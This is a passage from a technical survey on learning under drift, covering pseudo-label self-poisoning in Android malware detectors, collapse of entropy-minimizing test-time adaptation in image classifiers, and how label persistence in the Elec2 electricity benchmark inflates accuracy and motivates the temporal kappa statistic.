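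When the model's output differs from a benign label, the perceptron, one of the rules on Xu's list, subtracts 1 from the weight of every call in the app. The weights become +1, 0, −2 and −1, and the total falls to −2, so the model now labels the app benign, as the others do. A related piece of malware that sends messages, reads contacts and makes the new call would have scored +3 before the update. It now scores 0, so the model no longer labels it malware. If the next vote goes the same way, the weights fall further.

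Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, to address these flaws. They also measured how much noise in the pseudo-labels the method could tolerate, and recommended ways to update it with only high-quality pseudo-labels. According to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, DroidEvolver++ still deteriorates rapidly after a short time when it learns only from pseudo-labels.

Kan and colleagues nevertheless consider pseudo-labelling a promising way to cope with limited labelling capacity, provided that designers take great care to avoid negative feedback loops. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, because without true labels the alternative is usually a model that doesn't update at all, which also gets worse as malware changes. The useful question is therefore when self-training does better than leaving the model alone.

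### Why agreement among the models proves little

DroidEvolver relies on the vote to catch mistakes. If five models each misclassified 10% of apps, independently of one another, a simple majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. All five would be wrong together on one app in 100,000, so a unanimous verdict would be very strong evidence.

But DroidEvolver's five models use the same features and began with the same labelled apps. If a new family of malware makes up 5% of the stream and a linear model trained on 2011 apps classifies it as benign, all five will probably make the same mistake. Unanimous errors would then occur on at least 5% of apps, 5,000 times as often as if the models erred independently. Voting can average out errors specific to individual update rules, but not errors that come from the shared features and initial training data.

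Training on the vote makes the models even less independent. In the example above, only one of the five models was right, and the update made it wrong too. The next vote on a similar app would be unanimous, so an operator who used agreement as a stability check would see it improve, even though the pool had lost the only model that could have exposed the error.

### How far the data can move between updates

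Self-training can follow drift if the data move little between updates relative to the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If no example crosses the boundary, every pseudo-label is right, and the learner can move the boundary before the next shift. Kumar, Ma and Liang proved error bounds for self-training under gradual shift in 2020, and Alam, Piplai and Rastogi build on that work in ADAPT.

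Suppose each app has a single feature. Benign apps lie in a cluster centred at −1 and malware in an equally large one centred at +1, and each cluster extends 0.5 to either side of its centre. The learner puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two groups it has labelled. The boundary starts at 0, which leaves a margin of 0.5 on each side.

Now both clusters move 0.25 to the right. Benign apps lie between −1.25 and −0.25 and malware between 0.75 and 1.75, so the old boundary still labels every app correctly. The learner retrains on those labels and moves the boundary to 0.25, which restores the margin to 0.5. Over eight such shifts, the learner makes no errors and needs no true labels. The clusters end up centred at 1 and 3, with the boundary at 2.

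If the clusters instead move by 2 all at once, they end up in the same places, but the boundary is still at 0. Benign apps now lie between 0.5 and 1.5, where malware used to be, and malware lies further to the right. The learner therefore labels everything malware. It has no benign group from which to compute a new boundary, so more unlabelled data cannot help it. Its confidence does not fall either, because no app is closer to the boundary than before. Eight small shifts without retraining in between would have the same result, so gradual drift can have the same effect as sudden drift if the learner updates too rarely.

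The learner can sometimes recover from a shift larger than the margin. If both clusters move by 0.75 and apps are spread evenly within each cluster, the learner mislabels a quarter of the benign apps. The correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones, and the new boundary, at about 0.53, separates the clusters again.

The example is also easy for self-training because both clusters move together and stay equally far apart. Malware authors have a reason to move only their own cluster, towards the benign one. Suppose malware moves left in steps of 0.25 while benign apps stay where they are. The learner labels every app correctly for the first three steps, but the margin shrinks each time. At the fourth step, it labels an eighth of the malware as benign. After that, the clusters overlap, and no boundary on this one feature can separate them.

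Vaquet, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Incrementally Drifting Data Streams*, prove a version of the condition for learners that use a sliding window. They assume that all inputs shift together at a speed of at most L and that nothing else changes, so the data can move by at most wL in a window of length w. If undistorted inputs within a distance M + wL of each other almost never have different labels, then neither do observed inputs in the window that lie within M of each other. A learner can then safely copy a label from a near neighbour. They add that no method can work without labels if the drift is arbitrary and unknown.

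Their experimental results depended heavily on the data. In each experiment, a classifier trained with true labels for a while and then had to work without them. One dataset contained light spectra of sugar and coffee, to which the researchers added gradual drift. The other contained pressure readings from a water network with simulated leaks, some of which barely affected the pressure.

| Updating after the labels stop | Spectra accuracy | Leaks accuracy |
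|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 57.5% |
| On every pseudo-label | 88.7% | 63.0% |
| Only on pseudo-labels that are correct | 92.0% | 74.3% |
| On true labels | 93.6% | 94.0% |

On the spectra, self-labelling recovered more than 80% of the accuracy lost by not updating, but on the leaks it recovered only 15%. Vaquet and colleagues also tried three confidence scores, with automatic thresholds, to filter out doubtful pseudo-labels. Two of these filters did worse on the leaks than accepting every pseudo-label.

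The third row of the table shows a perfect filter, which no real system can have because it requires knowing which pseudo-labels are correct. Even this filter closes less than half of the gap on the leaks. Vaquet and colleagues attribute the weak results to noise, including different patterns of water use on weekdays and weekends. A perfect filter also discards every example that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier could learn the most from those examples.

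### Separate thresholds for malware and benign apps

A common filter accepts a pseudo-label only if the model's probability for that class exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. This works badly when one class drifts more than the other. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi found in ADAPT that models gave malware lower average probabilities than benign apps on two Android datasets, which they attribute to malware changing more. A single high threshold therefore tends to exclude new kinds of malware from the training data while accepting many benign apps.

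MORPH, a detector based on a neural network, uses a lower threshold for malware. Each month it picks apps at random from those whose malware probability exceeds that threshold, then adds an equal number of the apps it most confidently labels benign. Its designers argue that drift often makes malware look benign but rarely makes benign apps look malicious, so an uncertain malware label is still likely to be right, while an uncertain benign label is more likely to be wrong.

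The argument depends on how rare malware is. When malware is rare, false positives can be a small share of benign apps but a large share of malware verdicts. In the earlier calculation, a false-positive rate of 5.5% made 36% of those verdicts wrong. Random sampling above a low threshold would bring many such errors into the training data. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, two of whom also worked on MORPH, report that it has high false-positive rates.

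ADAPT also sets a threshold for each class, but adjusts it as the data change. It then creates altered copies of the training apps and applies mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% one malware app and 30% one benign app would be labelled 70% malware and 30% benign. Mixup discourages extreme probabilities and makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. This matters because ADAPT uses confidence to choose which pseudo-labels enter the training data. On five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF malware, ADAPT consistently did better than competing methods that learn from unlabelled data.

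Both systems keep the original labelled apps in the training data, and in MORPH these make up half of each batch. DroidEvolver trains only on pseudo-labelled apps after its initial training, so nothing in its updates pulls the weights back towards the true labels. Keeping old labels limits how far a run of bad pseudo-labels can move a model, but it can also teach an outdated concept after a real drift, as replay can.

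In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) adapt a Windows malware detector by training a model on labelled old files and unlabelled new ones together, so that it learns features that work in both periods, rather than using an old model to label the new files. They convert each file's bytes into a small greyscale image, and the model uses these images to assign pseudo-labels to the new files. They drop pseudo-labels that have low confidence or belong to files unlike others in their class, which still leaves more than 55% of the new files. A final classifier learns from the old labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. It works best with a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run, which carries more information than the image. Because this classifier learns from the image model's labels, agreement between the two would again be weak evidence that both are right.

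Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on monthly collections of Windows files from March to December 2024, in which 27% to 50% of the malware families were new compared with the month before. LFreeDA raised accuracy by up to 12.6% over a model that did not adapt and came within 4% of one trained on true labels for the new files. This is much better than DroidEvolver's record and supports Kan and colleagues' view that pseudo-labelling can work. But the test covered only ten months, compared with five years for DroidEvolver, so a slow decline might not have shown up.

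LFreeDA also needs enough examples of every class. It worked best with at least 244 new samples per class, and did poorly on a dataset where some classes were much smaller. This is a serious limit for malware, since a new family begins with only a few samples.

### Adding a few fresh labels

On the 2024 files, LFreeDA with pseudo-labels matched an earlier method that had true labels for 300 of the new samples. On an older benchmark, it matched the same method with 50 true labels. These results suggest that an organisation that can label a few hundred samples per update could get a similar benefit without self-training, and with less risk of self-poisoning.

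Active learning is meant to get the most out of such a budget by choosing which apps to send to analysts. Recent studies have cut labelling costs by up to a factor of eight this way, according to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi. Active learning can also be combined with pseudo-labelling. MORPH's designers found that pseudo-labels reduced the number of apps that analysts had to label, and ADAPT improved on the best previous Android results with the same number of labels.

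Most active learning methods for Android choose apps near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder (2026) argue that this rule has little theoretical basis as a way to adapt to new data. They propose ALPHA, a method that takes drift into account, and distinguish between new malware families, new variants of known families and changes in the overall mix of apps.

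Their objection is especially relevant to a detector that has poisoned itself. If repeated updates have led it to classify a malware family as benign, apps from that family lie far from the decision boundary, and a method that prioritises uncertain apps will send them to an analyst last. A labelled audit of randomly chosen apps would include them in proportion to their numbers.

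## Image classifiers that adapt by becoming more confident

A classifier trained on clear photographs makes far more mistakes in fog, in snow or through a dusty lens. Nobody can label new pictures every time the weather changes, so test-time adaptation updates the classifier using unlabeled pictures from the camera. DroidEvolver also updated on unlabeled data, using labels chosen by a vote. Many image classifiers use no labels and instead adjust their parameters to become more confident in what they already predict.

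### Tent and the entropy of a prediction

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which most of this work builds. Tent tries to reduce the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33 and a 99–1 prediction 0.06. A completely certain prediction has an entropy of 0, whether or not it is right.

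Tent trains less than 1% of a neural network's parameters, all of them in its normalization layers. The network turns an image into many intermediate measurements, or features. Its normalization layers standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiply the result by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from each new batch of images and trains γ and β. The network classifies each batch before updating on it, so each update affects only later images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training all the parameters never improved on the original network, and training only the last layer helped at first but then made the network worse.

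Tent relies on a link between confidence and accuracy. On artificially corrupted pictures, confident (low-entropy) predictions were more often right, and stronger corruption raised the entropy. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to photographs from 1,000 classes, Tent had a 44.0% error rate, against 49.9% for a network that only re-estimated the means and standard deviations. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was applied to house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. That network was already wrong most of the time, so making it more confident probably reinforced its mistakes.

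Wang and colleagues knew that a network can trivially reduce the entropy of its prediction for a single image to zero by giving all the probability to the class it already favours. They expected to prevent this by training shared parameters on whole batches, so that Tent could not adjust one prediction in isolation.

### How a correction turns into a collapse

A two-class example shows how far sharing parameters helps. The classifier computes one number for each image, the logit z, and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It answers A if z is positive and B if z is negative. The entropy changes with z at the rate

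dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p),

because dH/dp = ln((1 − p)/p) = −z and dp/dz = p(1 − p). To lower the entropy, a gradient step moves z in proportion to z · p(1 − p). This has the same sign as z, so the step pushes the logit away from zero on whichever side it starts. The push is strongest when the logit is about 1.5 away from zero. It fades for logits closer to zero and for very confident predictions.

Now suppose that images of A have a logit of +2, images of B have a logit of −2, and both are equally common. Fog adds the same shift to every logit. The classifier can adjust only a bias that it adds to all logits, so the pushes from the two classes add up. The update reduces the shift if the sum is negative and increases it if the sum is positive.

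| Shift | Logits of A and B | Push from A | Push from B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 and −1.0 | +0.136 | −0.197 | −0.061 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 and −0.5 | +0.100 | −0.118 | −0.018 |
| 1.6 | 3.6 and −0.4 | +0.093 | −0.096 | −0.003 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 and −0.3 | +0.087 | −0.073 | +0.014 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 and −0.1 | +0.076 | −0.025 | +0.051 |

At a shift of 1, the classifier is so confident about A that images of A have little effect on the bias, and images of B move it back, which is the correction Tent is supposed to make. At 1.7, the logit of B is so close to zero that images of B have almost no effect, and images of A move the bias further in their favor. The boundary between the two basins is at a shift of about 1.62. As with the drifting malware clusters, small shifts with updates in between do no harm, but a sudden shift of 1.7 takes the classifier past this boundary.

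The classifier gets every image right until the shift reaches 2. Without updates, a classifier with a shift of 1.9 would stay right for as long as the fog stayed the same. With a step size of 0.1 applied to the average of the two pushes, about 33 updates take the shift from 1.9 to 2, and a labelled audit during those updates would find no errors. The images of B then cross zero, both classes push in the same direction, and the classifier ends up calling everything A.

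Entropy is not a useful warning sign either. Its average is 0.365 before the fog and 0.398 at the edge. Beyond the edge it falls to 0.362 at a shift of 2.5 and 0.10 at a shift of 5. At both shifts the classifier gets half the images wrong, yet its entropy is lower than in clear weather.

### Collapse onto a few classes

Real networks fail in much the same way. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that end up assigning the same class to every image, especially when the images are severely corrupted. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two shortcuts that let a network lower its entropy without learning anything useful.

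One shortcut is to inflate the logits. If a two-class network multiplies a logit of 0.5 by ten, its probability rises from 62% to more than 99% and its entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.04, but its answer stays the same. The other shortcut is to align all the logits with one dominant class, as the bias did in the example above. When Chen and colleagues ran Tent on snowy images, the logits grew rapidly and the dominant class became stronger, while a more stable method limited both.

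In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced a collapse in a small simulation. They trained a classifier on two clouds of points, then rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise, entropy minimization found a good solution and stayed there. With much stronger noise, accuracy rose at first, so a brief test would have shown an improvement, but accuracy then collapsed while entropy kept falling. The parameters had passed through the good solution and continued towards the direction of the noise, because points that lie far apart along any direction allow confident predictions.

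Even in short runs, a fall in entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and strength in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was 0.22. They present this result as support for the method, and most combinations did improve on both measures. But with a correlation this weak, an operator cannot tell from entropy which networks got worse.

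Other internal signals also have problems. Press and colleagues found that a network's weights keep growing under entropy minimization, but the growth becomes visible only after accuracy has collapsed. Niu and colleagues found that gradients often explode at the start of a collapse and then quickly fade, so the small gradients at the end could easily be mistaken for successful convergence. They also found that the network's features become highly correlated with one another as soon as collapse occurs.

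Tent did not collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million images from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures from only ten classes.

### Tests on millions of images

Researchers originally tested these methods on one corruption at a time and restored the original weights before each new one, which gave errors little time to accumulate. A later test, Concatenated ImageNet-C, ran through all 15 corruptions, or 750,000 images, without a break. Press and colleagues considered this too short and built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run.

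Each CCC image has two corruptions. One gradually fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain, and the benchmark keeps the accuracy of an unadapted network roughly constant. Press and colleagues used three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions, for a total of 27 runs. They count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. The table gives the average accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, in per cent.

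| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New means and standard deviations only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (periodic resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA filters the images it learns from, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. ETA did better than EATA on the shorter test but scored 1.1% on CCC-Medium, so an engineer relying on the shorter test would have chosen the version that fails.

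The network in the second row, which only re-estimates its means and standard deviations, never collapsed, because it computes those numbers afresh from each batch without using its predictions. Tent adds entropy steps to the same re-estimation. On CCC-Easy, re-estimation alone scored 8.5 points above the unadapted network, while Tent scored 30 points below it.

EATA's good results did not hold for every network or implementation. With a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran EATA with a ResNet-50 in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and it scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard, compared with 1.3% without adaptation.

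*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same failure on shifts other than these synthetic corruptions, including ImageNet-R and DomainNet, which contain artistic renderings such as paintings and sketches. It also reports the failure in several newer methods that use a "mean teacher", a slowly changing average of the network that supplies the training targets and should in theory keep them stable.

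### Filtering, flat minima and asymmetry

EATA uses only images whose entropy is below 40% of the maximum, and gives more weight to the most confident of them. This should remove many wrong predictions, but in the two-class example it would make adaptation worse. At a shift of 1, images of A have an entropy of 0.19 and pass the filter, while images of B have an entropy of 0.58 and do not. Tent would have corrected this shift using the images of B, but without them EATA can only push the classifier towards A.

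EATA therefore has a second filter, which drops an image if its prediction resembles the average of earlier predictions. This limits the influence of a class that has begun to dominate. Chen and colleagues argue that filtering is only a partial remedy, because a threshold that works for one kind of image may not work for another, and the model can still lower the entropy of its predictions on the remaining images by collapsing.

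EATA's penalty for moving away from the original weights also slows useful adaptation. The later method PeTTA strengthens such a penalty as the network moves further away. In Lim and colleagues' tests, PeTTA was more accurate than the unadapted network at all three CCC levels, with 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0%. But Press and colleagues got better results at every level by only re-estimating means and standard deviations.

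SAR adds a search for flat minima to the filtering. It discards high-entropy images, which tend to produce large and noisy gradients. It then minimises the highest entropy the network would have anywhere within a small distance of its current weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes this as encouraging the model to lie in a flat area of the entropy surface, where a single bad update does little harm.

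However, the collapsed state is also flat. In the two-class example, the slope of the entropy approaches zero as both logits grow, so flatness stabilises a bad solution as well as a good one. SAR also works best with networks that normalise each image separately, because statistics from small or unbalanced batches are unreliable. An operator whose network normalises over batches would have to replace it.

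SAR², the extension of SAR in Niu and colleagues' 2025 paper, is meant to prevent collapse by constraining the network's internal features. It keeps a running average of the features for each class and penalises two warning signs, strong correlation between features and a central average that the network confidently assigns to one class. Because the penalties apply to class averages, a batch with many pictures of one class distorts them less than it would distort penalties on individual images. Niu and colleagues report a 21.9% gain in accuracy over SAR on a long stream with unbalanced labels. SAR² still uses the network's own predictions to match each image to a class average, so errors in those predictions can affect the averages.

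ZeroSiam instead relies on an asymmetry between two predictions made from the same features. For the first, the features go straight to the final layer. For the second, they first pass through a small extra layer, which initially changes nothing. ZeroSiam minimises the entropy of the second prediction and penalises its distance from the first, without letting that penalty change the first. The extra layer is too simple to learn much beyond shortcuts, so when it starts exploiting one, the two predictions move apart and the penalty grows.

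Chen and colleagues argue that this rules out constant predictions as a solution. The formula alone does not rule them out, because the entropy and the distance would both be zero if both branches gave the same certain answer to every image. The protection must come from the way training proceeds, and their proof of stability depends on additional assumptions. The experimental support is stronger. In one test, accuracy rose from Tent's 47.3% to 60.7% with a fixed random layer and to 64.1% with a trainable one.

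They compared the remedies on five networks, using the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. One test mixed all 15 corruptions in a stream of 750,000 images. In a harsher test, the networks adapted only on images they had initially misclassified, and then classified the whole dataset. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the time one network took to process 50,000 images.

| Method | Mixed corruptions | Adapting only on misclassified images | Seconds |
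|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9 | 29.0 | – |
| Tent | 14.3 | 21.7 | 193 |
| EATA | 42.9 | 33.5 | 197 |
| SAR | 39.5 | 33.8 | 382 |
| ZeroSiam | 44.2 | 52.0 | 193 |

On mixed corruptions, ZeroSiam's lead over EATA is small, and EATA did better on one of the five networks. The difference between them is clear in the second test. Filtering helps little there because every image that passes the filter is one that the original network got wrong. A network can still improve by becoming more confident in wrong answers, because each update changes parameters that all images share and can therefore correct answers that started out wrong.

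Asymmetry also takes little compute, while SAR takes about twice as long as Tent. ZeroSiam looks like the best of these remedies on this evidence, but the mixed stream was only a tenth as long as a CCC run, and ETA also seemed to be working well at that length.

### Resets and the learning they discard

RDumb, which did best in the CCC table, runs ETA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It is not designed to prevent collapse, but the resets limit how long errors can accumulate. The operator has to store a copy of the original weights, which is easy, and choose a reset interval. In a tuning test, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with every 1,000 and 46.4% with every 2,000, so resetting somewhat late barely reduced accuracy.

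The main objection to resetting on a fixed schedule is that it discards useful learning along with the errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports a sharp drop in accuracy after each reset and notes that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. Its method achieved comparable results without any tuning.

Lim and colleagues measured how resets affected accuracy on CCC-Hard by comparing the ten batches before each reset with the ten after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and the others raised it by 4.3 points. After a harmful reset, RDumb needed an average of 214 batches to match its best accuracy from the ten batches before the reset.

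Press and colleagues had already answered this. In their tests, ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a reset leads to a short period of poor predictions followed by a longer period of good ones. The two groups agree on the length of the delay but disagree about how much it matters. Lim and colleagues say recovery takes up 20% of all updates, but if it follows only the 40% of resets that did harm, the figure is closer to 9%. Their measure is also demanding, because the best of ten small batches is partly luck.

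The objection has better support in streams where old conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated the same four severe corruptions 20 times. ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones, averaged 38.0% accuracy without resets and 37.2% with a reset every 1,000 updates. With their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last. A network that regularly goes back to its original weights cannot build up knowledge of the corruptions in this way.

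*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model only when something seems wrong. One version tracks the entropy of the predictions and resets when it is unusually far above or below its recent average. Another tracks changes in the predicted probabilities. On nine CCC-Medium streams of a million images each, fixed resets gave an accuracy of 41.6%, and the two triggered versions gave 44.2% and 43.8%. The entropy trigger gained 5.7 points when the corruption changed fastest but only 0.5 when it changed slowest. The trigger has its own threshold to tune, and Mishra acknowledges that unbalanced classes or noisy pseudo-labels could make its signals unreliable.

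Mishra also tried a soft reset, which moves every weight only partway back. It did no better than the fixed schedule, at about 41.7% for both triggers, although the figure for the best blend in a separate tuning test was 44.3%. A soft reset keeps some of the useful learning but also some of every harmful change.

Adaptive and Selective Reset instead chooses which layers to restore. When the predictions in a batch concentrate on fewer classes than the recent average, it restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It restores more layers if the concentration is severe. It also pulls important weights towards their averages over earlier periods, and pulls harder when the adapted network often disagrees with the original one.

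On CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with Adaptive and Selective Reset. Lim and colleagues report the gain over fixed resets as 44%, a relative figure equal to 6.8 percentage points. On CCC-Easy, the gain over fixed resets was 1.7 points. After a harmful reset, recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. Accuracy on CCC-Hard fell by about four points when resets followed a fixed schedule and by about five when every reset covered the whole network, so both parts of the design contributed. The method takes 0.20 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID, and has several more settings to choose.

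Its trigger responds to one-sided predictions, which can come from a collapsing network or from a real change in the images. A classifier whose camera turns towards a field of sheep should predict "sheep" most of the time. Lim and colleagues argue that resetting is still worthwhile in such cases, because one-sided predictions produce one-sided updates even when they are correct. In their test, a lower threshold caused more unnecessary resets and improved accuracy. This result is in tension with their criticism of RDumb's unnecessary resets, but a reset that leaves most of the network intact discards much less of what it has learned.

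All these resets depend on the original weights still being a good starting point. They are in these benchmarks, because fog changes an image of a dog but not its correct label. A spam filter or fraud detector also faces real drift, where what counts as spam or fraud changes. Restoring its original weights would undo the damage from its own updates but also bring back an outdated definition, and the operator would need fresh labels to know which effect mattered more.

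## The electricity-price stream and predictors that repeat the last label

The malware detector and the image classifiers went wrong without access to true labels. A learner that gets the true label right after each prediction can also settle on a poor solution if the labels tend to repeat. It can achieve a low test-then-train error by predicting whatever label it saw last, and its error will stay low on more data of the same kind. Researchers often use this error to decide whether a method copes with drift.

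### The Elec2 dataset

Harries compiled the Electricity dataset, or Elec2, in 1999 from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia. It has 45,312 records, one for each half-hour from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. The inputs include the day, the time, electricity demand in New South Wales and neighbouring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer between the two states. The label is UP if the price is above its average over the last 24 hours and DOWN if it is below. About 58% of the labels are DOWN.

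Seasons, shifting habits and market expansion changed the data during those years, so Elec2 became a standard test for methods that adapt to drift. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) counted more than 70 experiments that had used it by December 2013.

The label usually stays the same from one half-hour to the next because the 24-hour average barely moves in that time. Once high evening demand pushes the price above the average, the price can stay there for hours. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) reports that UP follows UP 83% of the time and DOWN follows DOWN 87% of the time. At those rates, runs of UP labels last about three hours on average, and runs of DOWN labels last nearly four.

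### Repeating the last label

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a predictor that ignores the inputs and always repeats the previous label. Different papers call it the no-change, persistent or blind classifier. It was right 85.3% of the time on Elec2, compared with the 51% expected if the labels were independent.

Žliobaitė ran 11 learners in a standard software package, and only two beat the no-change predictor's accuracy of 85.3%, scoring 88.6% and 86.7%. Of 17 published results for adaptive methods, six were above 85.3%. The lowest was 68.9%, and the highest, 89.6%, was measured on only part of the dataset.

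Most of the other learners would have scored higher by copying the last label, so these figures don't show that they were doing so. A researcher could improve a method from 76% to 82%, compare it only with other learners, and report progress in handling drift, even though the method still does worse than repeating the last label, which requires no model.

### Why false alarms raise accuracy

Many adaptive methods attach a drift alarm to an ordinary classifier. When the alarm fires, the method discards the classifier and trains a new one on recent data. On a stream with long runs of equal labels, a false alarm can help, even though it throws away good training data.

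Suppose a stream has two equally common labels, each of which persists from one step to the next with probability 0.85. Nothing else about the stream changes, so every drift alarm is false. A learner ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last reset. It is right about half the time if it never resets, 71% of the time if it has only the last five labels, 76% with the last three, and 85% with only the last one, because it then repeats the last label, just as the no-change predictor does.

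A classifier that uses the inputs can also drift towards the same behaviour. Naive Bayes, for example, multiplies the evidence from the inputs by the share of each label in its training data. If it was reset ten records ago and nine of the ten labels since were UP, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of UP. It will then predict UP even when the inputs favour DOWN by 3 to 1.

Žliobaitė showed the effect on Elec2 with an alarm that fires at random. Without alarms, a learner that uses only labels always predicts DOWN and is right 58% of the time. As the alarms become more frequent, its accuracy rises towards 85%. De Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, tried random resets on real classifiers. Naive Bayes with a 2% chance of a reset at each record reached 83.7% accuracy. In Žliobaitė's tests, naive Bayes without resets reached 74.2%,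 and a classifier with DDM, a widely used drift alarm, reached 82.7%.

Runs of identical labels are enough by themselves for random alarms to raise accuracy on Elec2. If Elec2 really drifts, a random reset will also sometimes discard outdated data and improve the classifier, but this cannot be the whole explanation for the gains. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this with two shuffled versions of the data. In the first, they kept the labels in their original order but shuffled the inputs among records with the same label. This removed any change over time in what UP and DOWN records look like but left the runs intact, and random alarms still raised accuracy. In the second, they shuffled whole records, which destroyed the runs as well, and random alarms lowered accuracy.

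Researchers commonly judge a new drift alarm by the accuracy of the classifier it resets. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Bifet showed that a "detector" that does not detect change can improve that accuracy, and argued that accuracy should not be the only test of an alarm. According to de Almeida and colleagues' summary of the paper, this detector fires at regular intervals and beats some of the best real alarms on Elec2 and on a dataset of forest types. Bifet suggested using artificial streams, where the times of the drifts are known, and measuring false alarms and missed drifts directly.

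### The temporal kappa statistic

Bifet and colleagues proposed scoring a classifier by how much it improves on the no-change predictor. If p is the classifier's accuracy and p′ is the accuracy of the no-change predictor on the same data, the temporal kappa statistic is

κₜ = (p − p′)/(1 − p′).

A perfect classifier scores 1, one that matches the no-change predictor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table applies the formula to some of the accuracies Žliobaitė measured on Elec2.

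| Method | Accuracy | Temporal kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging (an ensemble of trees) | 88.6% | 0.22 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding option tree | 86.7% | 0.10 |
| No-change predictor | 85.3% | 0 |
| Classifier with DDM alarm | 82.7% | −0.18 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | −0.76 |
| Always the most common label | 57.5% | −1.89 |

Cohen's older kappa statistic has the same form but replaces p′ with the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the classifier does. On Elec2 that accuracy is about 51%, so the no-change predictor gets a respectable kappa of 0.70, and a reader can't tell from that score that the predictor ignored the inputs.

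Temporal kappa has a blind spot of its own when one label is rare. Bifet and colleagues also examined a dataset of daily ozone readings in which only 3% of days have high ozone. A classifier that never predicts high ozone is right 97% of the time, and the no-change predictor 94% of the time, so the useless classifier gets a temporal kappa of about 0.5. Its ordinary kappa is 0. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric mean of the two statistics, with any negative value counted as zero. (The notation is a trap for readers, since the 2013 paper writes κ⁺ for temporal kappa and the 2014 paper writes κ⁺ for the combined measure.)

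A positive score doesn't show that a method handles drift. A learner could score slightly above zero by copying the last label nearly all the time and using the inputs in a few easy cases.

### The case for using past labels

Label persistence is also, arguably, good evidence that a learner should use. In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, Read (2018) argues that examples in a drifting stream cannot be independent. Once a stream has moved to a new concept, the next example will probably come from that concept too, so recent examples carry information about it. This holds even for a single sudden change, because nobody knows in advance when it will happen.

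Read concludes that a learner should follow the concept continuously instead of waiting for a drift alarm and starting again. Gradient descent can do this if its step size does not shrink. On Elec2, Read's version scored 85.9%, close to the 86.2% of an ensemble of 100 trees with drift alarms, and ran much faster. But both scores are within a percentage point of the no-change predictor's, so Elec2 adds little to the argument. Read is also defending tracking a moving concept, which is different from copying labels.

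The direct defence of using past labels comes from Žliobaitė and colleagues, Read among them. The best prediction uses all the evidence available, and if the last label is available it belongs in the calculation. They take an ordinary classifier's probability for each label and multiply it by

P(label now | last label)/P(label).

With two equally common labels that persist with probability 0.85, the factor is 1.7 for the last label and 0.3 for the other. Suppose the last label was UP and the inputs alone give UP a probability of 40%. The products are 0.68 for UP and 0.18 for DOWN, so the corrected probability of UP is 79%. The prediction changes to DOWN only if the inputs alone give DOWN a probability above 85%.

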